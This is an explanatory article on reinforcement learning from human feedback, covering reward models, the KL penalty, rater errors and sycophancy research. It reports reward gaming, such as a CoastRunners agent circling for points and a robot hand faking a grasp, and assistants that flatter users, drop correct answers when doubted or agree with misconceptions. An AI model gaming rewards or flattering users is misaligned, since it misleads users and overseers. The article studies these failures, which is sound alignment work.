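# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a case of relocated alignment difficulty

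## How RLHF replaced a written goal with human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a rule written in advance. People pick the better of two outputs. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its present form in 2017, on simulated robots and video games. By 2023 the developers of most well-known chatbots were using it before release.

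RLHF was developed to solve a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy (the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing actions) tries things out, a reward function scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. The algorithm uses only this score, which somebody has to write code to compute, and has no direct access to what the designers want.

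Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the researchers who trained an agent on the game assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same green blocks repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, which gives small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are "potential-based", which in essence means that each reward depends on a change of position, so a loop back to the same place earns nothing overall. The rewards in CoastRunners did not meet this condition,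 because the agent could earn points from the green blocks on every lap.

More careful programming would have avoided this particular trap, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (NeurIPS 2022) proves a limit on what care can achieve. The paper calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected score on one while lowering it on the other. Across all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random among actions), two functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. So for any useful stand-in that ranks policies differently from the intended reward, some change of policy raises the stand-in's score while lowering the intended one. Training may not find that change, and useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite.

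### The 2017 method

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) begins with tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a good reward function based on a robot's sensor readings. A system can instead imitate human demonstrations or infer a reward from them, but people cannot demonstrate how to move a body very unlike their own, though they can often recognise good movement. Having a person score everything the policy does would take far too much human time, because the policies of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore collected a small number of human judgements and trained a network on them to score the rest.

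The policy begins by acting more or less at random. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it, with the reward model's predictions in the place where a game score would normally go. From the record of the policy's behaviour a program cuts clips one to two seconds long and shows them to a rater in pairs. The rater picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", which took three to five seconds on average. The choice of pairs is not random either. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent out the pairs on which the three disagreed most. (Their own tests showed that this selection made results worse on some tasks.)

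The researchers asked people for comparisons because their answers were more consistent than when they had to give a number. A later OpenAI team working on text came to the same conclusion. Its raters first scored samples from 1 to 10, but their scores drifted as the model's samples changed.

Turning picks into scores needs a theory of how the two relate. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the moments of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. Then

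P(rater prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose clips A and B each have 25 steps, and the reward model gives an average reward of 0.10 per step to A and 0.06 to B. The totals are 2.5 and 1.5, so the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 on this scale corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

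Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. A tie counts half for each clip, and "can't tell" answers are dropped. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, a score gap of 5 predicts 94% agreement instead of more than 99%, so a single wrong click on an easy pair no longer counts as overwhelming evidence.

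The formula gives every clip one number, and only differences between numbers matter, so the scale has no natural zero. It also doesn't distinguish a near-tie from a disagreement among raters. A gap of 1 may mean that all raters find A slightly better but sometimes misjudge, or that 73% of raters firmly prefer A and 27% just as firmly prefer B.

As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour. Raters compare clips of this behaviour, and the reward model is refitted while the policy continues to learn. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and some agents playing Pong learned to keep a rally going forever without trying to score.

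On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons from a human rater brought the policy close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the real reward function. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always answered according to the true score, the learned reward did slightly better than the real one. The researchers guessed that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained policy beat the standard algorithm because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, and an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes one. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the policy fell short of ordinary training even when a program gave error-free answers.

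These data are limited because every human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the robot tasks. Still, the saving in effort is hard to dispute. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the paper estimates that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, compares this with a reward function that the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. The function multiplies the speed of backward rotation by one plus three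 small bonuses, for height, effort at the joints and backward movement, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. It worked, but by OpenAI's own account the flip was much less elegant. The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so the comparison did not test a hard case in which raters and designers disagree.

### From clips to text

Summaries and friendly replies have no built-in score, which made language an obvious next place to try the method. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already trained to predict text, and asked raters to choose the best of four continuations of a passage. For matters of style, 5,000 such choices were enough for raters to prefer the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Summarization needed 60,000 choices, and the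 resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the article.

A language model starts out knowing how to write, and the pursuit of reward can destroy that. When the researchers trained a model only to please a program that detects positive sentiment, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Their remedy, which they took from earlier work on dialogue and music, was to charge the policy for moving away from where it began. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

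R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as it is here. The penalty keeps the text fluent and close to the kind of output that raters judged to train the reward model, where its scores are meaningful.

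Ziegler and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off, a policy in which each answer's probability is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so the starting model's probabilities have little influence compared with the reward. Theory does not determine the right value of β. In the style experiments, the researchers adjusted it during training until the divergence reached a target they had chosen, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment.

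The penalty keeps the model's output close to natural language, but it does not ensure that the reward favours good text. One night a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but was trained to produce the text that would be rated lowest. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent.

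Summaries got much better the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, in large batches, and trained their raters closely. 61% of the time, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to those written by the posts' authors. A model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred 43% of the time.

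The same paper makes use of a simpler way to get more out of a reward model, with no further training of the policy. Best-of-N draws N answers to a prompt from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from the starting model can be worked out exactly. An answer that outscores a fraction q of the model's answers comes out of the procedure N × q^(N−1) times as often as before, and if no two answers tie, the average logarithm of that ratio is

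KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of sixteen draws gives a KL divergence from the original model of about 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of a thousand gives 5.9. Matching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment would take around 60,000 draws per prompt. Best-of-N therefore applies mild optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes outputs towards high predicted reward. Reinforcement learning can apply much more, with good or bad results.

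InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, applied these methods to whatever OpenAI's customers asked. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages. The contractors first wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 further prompts to train the reward model. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so it produces many comparisons with little extra work. The last stage was reinforcement learning against the reward model, with the KL penalty and an extra term that trained the policy to keep predicting ordinary text, because without it scores on some standard language tests fell. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3,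 which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

That pipeline no longer describes how developers train leading models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change in post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. By 2024, published recipes had replaced the separate reward model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. They had also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs. Companies that kept their recipes private still used many rounds of RLHF. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on verifiable rewards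 at large scale. The 2026 recipes train specialist models separately and then merge them. DeepSeek's V4, from April, combines ten or more, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, and it mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Verifiable rewards are a return to hand-written reward functions for tasks where someone can write a good one. Human comparisons and their substitutes are still used for other tasks.

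### A reduction with five assumptions

A reduction is an argument that solving one smaller problem would be enough to solve a larger one. In RLHF the larger problem is to make a system do what its designers want, and the smaller one is to get people to tell which of two outputs is better. What connects them is a chain in which each link stands in for the one before:

true goal → rater judgement → reward model → policy

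If every link held perfectly, a policy that scored well under the reward model would also do well on the true goal. This requires five things to be true.

1. *Raters can see what matters.* Whatever makes an output good or bad has to show up in the clip or on the page. The standard rewards for simulated robots include a charge for using large forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it from their tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see force. In another of their experiments a robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object looked as if it had grasped it.

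2. *Raters judge it correctly.* Seeing everything is no help to someone who draws the wrong conclusion, or who has no time to draw any. The 2017 agent with human raters never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so on many pairs at least one of them was wrong or there was no single right answer to find.

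3. *The reward model predicts their judgements on new outputs.* OpenAI tested this by training reward models on four-fifths of its contractors at a time. The models predicted the choices of those contractors 72.4% of the time and the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, a small loss.

4. *Training does not push the policy to where the model is wrong.* This is a stricter demand than good average prediction. Imagine a reward model that scores 99 outputs in 100 properly and gives the hundredth a wildly inflated mark. Measured on random outputs it looks excellent. Best-of-100 will include at least one of the bad outputs 63% of the time, and whenever it does, that is the output it keeps. The KL penalty exists largely because of this assumption.

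5. *Those giving feedback want what the designers want.* Ouyang and colleagues are frank about whose wishes went into InstructGPT: those of contractors living mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote their instructions, and of the customers who sent the prompts. The instructions themselves could pull away from the goal. During training the contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

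The hard part of the original problem can reappear inside any assumption of the reduction. This is called relocated difficulty, and it happened in the 2017 experiments. Written guidance told the contractors who rated the robots to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and explained what better meant. For the one-legged Hopper, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first and speed to the right broke ties. Somebody still had to decide how much height mattered relative to distance. The researchers made that decision in a sentence of English instead of a coefficient, and the reward model learned it from the raters' answers.

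Some faults in RLHF don't fit the definition of a relocated difficulty. A contractor who clicks the wrong button adds an error that a hand-written reward would not have had, and more data will average much of it out. A method that relocates a difficulty can still be useful, because the difficulty may be easier to handle in its new place. English instructions are quicker to write and easier to correct than reward code, and raters can fill gaps in them with common sense, which code lacks.

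In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) offer a way to judge how bad a given relocation is. They sort RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could fix, and fundamental ones, which require another method or safeguards outside it. Carelessness, a restricted view and the choice of unrepresentative raters are tractable. People's inability to evaluate very difficult work is fundamental, and so is the fact that they can be misled, because the reward model learns from approval and has no access to what deserves approval. They call the line between the two categories soft, since limited time and attention can leave a rater in much the same position as a bad camera angle does, even when all the information is on the screen.

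## Errors that raters make when they compare answers

The reduction's second assumption is that raters who can see everything relevant will judge it correctly. They often don't, and the effect on training depends on whether different raters make the same mistakes. A rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error. It is as likely to favour one answer as the other, and the next rater probably won't repeat it. If something about an answer, such as a confident tone or agreement with raters' opinions, misleads most people in the same direction, the error is systematic, and asking more people only makes the wrong judgment look better supported.

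### What more comparisons can fix

To allow for random error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so the error rate on an obvious pair is 5%. Averaging reduces such errors quickly. If each rater is right 84% of the time and raters err independently, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. Training the reward model has much the same effect. Most pairs get a single comparison, but the network is fitted to thousands of pairs at once, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

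Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Out of 100 comparisons, the wrong answer should win about 55, but luck typically shifts the count by five in either direction, and the correct answer still gets a majority about 13% of the time. A count of 55 would not rule out an even split among raters, because it is compatible with any true share from about 45% to 65%. With 10,000 comparisons, luck typically shifts the share by only half a percentage point, and a majority for the correct answer becomes practically impossible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in favour of the wrong answer.

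Allowing for random choices by raters makes this slightly worse. If a tenth of their choices are coin flips, an overall share of 55% for the wrong answer implies that the other choices favor it 55.6% of the time, and the learned gap rises to 0.22.

Training the policy then amplifies the raters' preference. When β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or 7.4. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the wrong one 88% of the time afterward, although barely more than half of the raters preferred it.

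In practice, the 10,000 comparisons in the example would be of different pairs that share a feature, here that the worse answer is the more confident one. The reward model learns, in effect, to give a bonus for confidence, and it applies that bonus to questions that no rater has seen.

### Qbert and the copying summarisers

The early experiments gave the first hints of rater error. On Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons got stuck on the first level, while a policy trained on comparisons by a program that knew the true score eventually came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning. Both used the same learning algorithm, so the trouble probably lay in the human answers. The short clips of the game may have confused the raters, which would fit a more general finding by Christiano and colleagues that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short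 clip. However, the human result comes from one run, and it doesn't show what kind of error the raters made. They may have misread the clips in the same way and so taught the policy the wrong goal, or they may have given enough random answers to obscure the right one.

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for the posts and 98% of the time for the articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones people had written for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries.

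The researchers give two explanations for why raters preferred copied sentences. The first is that the instructions told raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models had stuck to the facts in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained only to imitate human summaries. But accuracy does not easily explain why raters preferred copied sentences even to summaries written by people. The second explanation, which the researchers suspected, is that some raters may mainly have checked whether the words appeared in the original, because that is quick to do.

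The follow-up by Stiennon and colleagues helps separate these explanations because closely trained raters judged some of the same material. On news articles, these raters also preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers mostly agreed after checking by hand, so the 2019 raters may have been right about news. On Reddit posts, simple copying did badly with the trained raters, whereas the 2019 raters had preferred the first three sentences to the posters' own summaries 97% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways (the later one kept only posts whose summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths), but much of the 2019 raters' preference for copying on Reddit seems to have come from how they worked.

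Quality control did not stop raters from using a shortcut. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters in 2019, first had a small trusted group answer many questions. It then mixed the questions on which that group agreed into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This catches carelessness but not a shortcut that the trusted group also uses, and it may even remove people who avoid the shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar danger in their own evaluation. They called it "perilous" to judge a model with the same people whose answers had trained it, because the model may have learned those people's quirks.

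### What agreement rates measure

Developers rarely have an answer key, so they measure how often two people choose the same output. The published figures are hard to compare directly because the 2019 raters chose the best of four outputs, where two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time, while later raters chose between two, where they would agree 50% of the time. The last column below rescales the figures so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

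| Study | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Raters with raters | 46% | 28 |
| | Researchers with raters | 38% | 17 |
| | Researchers with researchers | 61% | 48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with raters | 77% | 54 |
| | Researchers with researchers | 73% | 46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, customers' requests | Raters with raters, screened group | 72.6% | 45 |
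| | Raters with raters, unscreened group | 77.3% | 55 |

Researchers agreed with one another about as often in 2020 as in 2019, so judging summaries had not become easier. But their agreement with the raters rose from 17 to 54. Between those years, OpenAI started giving raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. This took thousands of hours of the raters' time and a lot of the researchers' time.

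Agreement gives an estimate of accuracy if every pair has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also measured accuracy more directly. They asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to choose between the versions, and those people chose the edited version 84.1% of the time. The pairs were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but both figures suggest that raters got about one comparison in six wrong.

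The estimate fails when errors are systematic. If all the raters fall for the same trick, they agree perfectly and are always wrong. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test for, among other things, spotting harmful outputs. A second group from the same vendors took no such test, and its members agreed with one another more often. They may have judged better or relied more on the same simple cues, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

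### How a confident tone hides mistakes

To measure an error that raters share, someone has to check the answers independently of them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this for the effect of tone. They had five language models summarise news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers and was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rate. The results for factual errors, excluding refusals, were as follows.

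| Tone of the answer | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the authors marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments of accuracy would learn to reward assertiveness, the tone that came with the most mistakes.

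Hosking and colleagues' own figures are less solid than they look. The researchers knew what they expected to find, and each percentage is based on about 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' leniency towards confident text is better supported. A third group rated how assertive each answer sounded, and the crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the more assertive answers, with or without a hidden instruction. Complex language, which Hosking and colleagues had also expected to impress people, made little difference to the number of errors the crowdworkers reported.

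Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors. In an earlier round of the study, some pairs included an answer to a different request, and raters scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect how they judge everything else. If so, raters can judge an unimpressive answer to be less accurate than it is.

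Even the errors that raters notice may have little effect on their overall judgment. In the earlier round, one group checked 900 outputs for ten types of error and another group gave each output an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual mistakes and misstatements of the source text had much smaller effects. Overall scores followed the errors somewhat more closely when raters had just gone through the list of errors.

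Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that RLHF makes models sound more confident, but they call it preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, though the two models differ in many other ways.

### Errors that come from the raters' working conditions

Raters' circumstances can also cause shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods spent on distressing material change how people judge answers. They expect raters under strain to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that steer the user towards practical help. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material could develop the same bias.

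Bias and correlation among raters cause different errors. If a fifth of the comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Adding more raters under the same conditions does not reduce this shift. Correlation between raters makes random error larger than the number of raters suggests. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and the correlation within each cluster is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

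These numbers are illustrations, and the paper's proposed audit has not been tried on any data. It would give a model 200 prompts, ranging from grief and loneliness to neutral questions, and measure how quickly and how strongly its answers validate the user. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. A positive result would show only that the measurements pick up differences in style. Tracing those differences to raters would take controlled experiments with raters or records of who rated what and when, which companies keep private. A model may also be warm because the company wanted it to be. The evidence that the work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little about the people who compare answers for RLHF.

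The paper's point about testing holds even if its hypothesis is wrong. Developers usually check a reward model against comparisons held back from training. If the same pool of people supplied both the training and the test comparisons, the reward model scores well by reproducing their shared bias. OpenAI's test on groups of InstructGPT raters left out of training has this limit, because all the raters passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. Using AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, so its preferences may have passed into the new model without any human rater. Raters who consult the same chatbot before answering would introduce a shared bias in much the same way.

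### When raters want different things

Some disagreement between raters isn't error. In a study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that people's beliefs and identities affect which comments they call toxic. If 55% of raters want blunt feedback on an essay and 45% want gentle feedback, their comparisons look the same as those in the example of the confident wrong answer, and training treats them the same way. Blunt feedback gets the higher score, and the policy then gives it nearly every time, even to people who prefer gentle feedback.

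Someone who chose the confident answer would presumably switch on learning that it was false, but someone who prefers gentle feedback has no mistake to correct. Using more careful or better-informed raters therefore reduces error but not this kind of disagreement.

Ziegler and colleagues describe raters who had to choose between summaries with different faults, such as one that was inaccurate and another that was incomplete. Honest people weigh such faults differently, so careless raters were hard to identify quickly. The researchers suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real. OpenAI narrowed a question in a similar way for InstructGPT. It stopped asking raters whether an output was potentially harmful, because the answer required too much speculation about how people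 would use the output, and asked instead about specific things such as violent content.

Stiennon and colleagues could treat their own judgement as the standard for summaries because they had defined the task that way. They say this is probably inappropriate for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, they recommend that developers hire raters from the groups the technology affects and let them help define good behaviour.

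### Why comparisons can still beat a written rule

Hand-written rewards are not safer in general. A written rule has no random error, but its mistakes are all systematic, so it repeats each one on every output it applies to. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated people. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their reward model still agreed with raters 62% of the time. Picking the best of N summaries by ROUGE also improved quality less than picking by the reward model, and the improvement stopped sooner. Similarly, when Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write cheerful text, raters preferred the model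 trained on human choices to one trained on an automatic sentiment score 77% of the time.

Raters were the judges in both tests, so any taste they shared with the people who supplied the training comparisons counted in favour of RLHF. The 2017 experiments avoid this problem because the simulated robots had a true score that the researchers could check afterwards. In those experiments, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from a program that knew the true score. On the four-legged Ant, human comparisons were more useful than the program's, apparently because raters were told to prioritise standing upright, which taught the policy better than the small bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

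## Sycophancy: how a preference for agreement is learned and strengthened

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is a good example of how RLHF passes on an error that raters share, because researchers have measured it in raters' comparisons, reward models and trained policies.

### Sycophancy in early chatbots

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave language models multiple-choice questions from users who first introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view, and larger models did so more often. Because the questions concerned opinions, the study did not show whether assistants in everyday use would also give up factual accuracy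 to agree with users.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants for sycophancy: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They asked each assistant to comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, then asked again with an added sentence such as "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive. The assistants' comments were consistently more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. One argument explained, correctly, that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 praised the argument's physics when the user liked it, but falsely objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of visible wavelengths when the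 user disliked it.

In a second test, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 then changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions, including those it had answered correctly. A user's doubt is a reason to check an answer, but the assistants switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, so the changes made their answers less accurate overall. The same was true of answers the assistant had rated at least 95% certain.

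Accuracy also fell, by up to 27%, when the user tentatively proposed a wrong answer, adding "but I'm really not sure". Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The last test used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. When a user credited one to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it.

All five assistants had been through pretraining, imitation of example answers and training on human feedback, so the tests can't show which stage caused the behaviour. The researchers looked at the comparisons to find out whether human feedback contributed.

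### What raters' comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, better written, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 for a tie. The researchers then estimated a weight α for each feature in the formula

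P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap written as a weighted sum of human-readable features. It predicted 71.3% of the held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

All else equal, no single feature shifted an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A 6-point shift means raters choose the answer with the feature 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

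The agreement feature covers more than sycophancy. An assistant that gives short recipes to a user who likes them matches that user's preferences, so part of the effect is ordinary helpfulness. The control for truthfulness is also limited by GPT-4's ability to recognise false answers.

A second experiment avoided both problems by using statements known to be wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each test conversation, a user stated one misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 then scored three replies: a bare correction written by a person, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user.

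The reward model preferred replies that agreed with a user's misconception to bare corrections 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. Corrections with explanations are a fairer comparison. The reward model usually preferred these to agreement, but it preferred agreement 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Claude 2 had rated these misconceptions the most likely to be true, so the reward model may have lacked the knowledge to recognize them as false. The researchers also concede that a few statements on their list may be correct.

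Crowdworkers, five for each pair, did somewhat better overall but also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Most of their errors probably came from being persuaded by a convincing case for a falsehood rather than from wanting their own opinion confirmed, since they had no internet access and had not stated the misconception themselves.

The effect of optimising against this reward model was mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers less often adopted users' wrong suggestions or repeated their misattributions of poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated misattributions more often, and its feedback became more biased towards what the user liked. When the researchers added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked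 for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the same reward model picked consistently less sycophantic answers, so it could distinguish accuracy from agreement better than it did in ordinary scoring.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A theory should explain why the same reward model can raise sycophancy in one case and lower it in another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution that Ziegler and colleagues gave for training with a KL penalty, which reweights the starting policy's answers by exp(r/β). Let k stand for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Then

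agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(g, exp(k × r)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(k × r), and both Z and the covariance are computed over the starting policy's answers. To prove the formula, note that the average of g after training is the starting policy's average of g × exp(k × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. The formula holds for any behaviour g, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(k × r) among the starting policy's answers.

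For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, M₁ is the average of exp(k × r) over agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over correcting answers.

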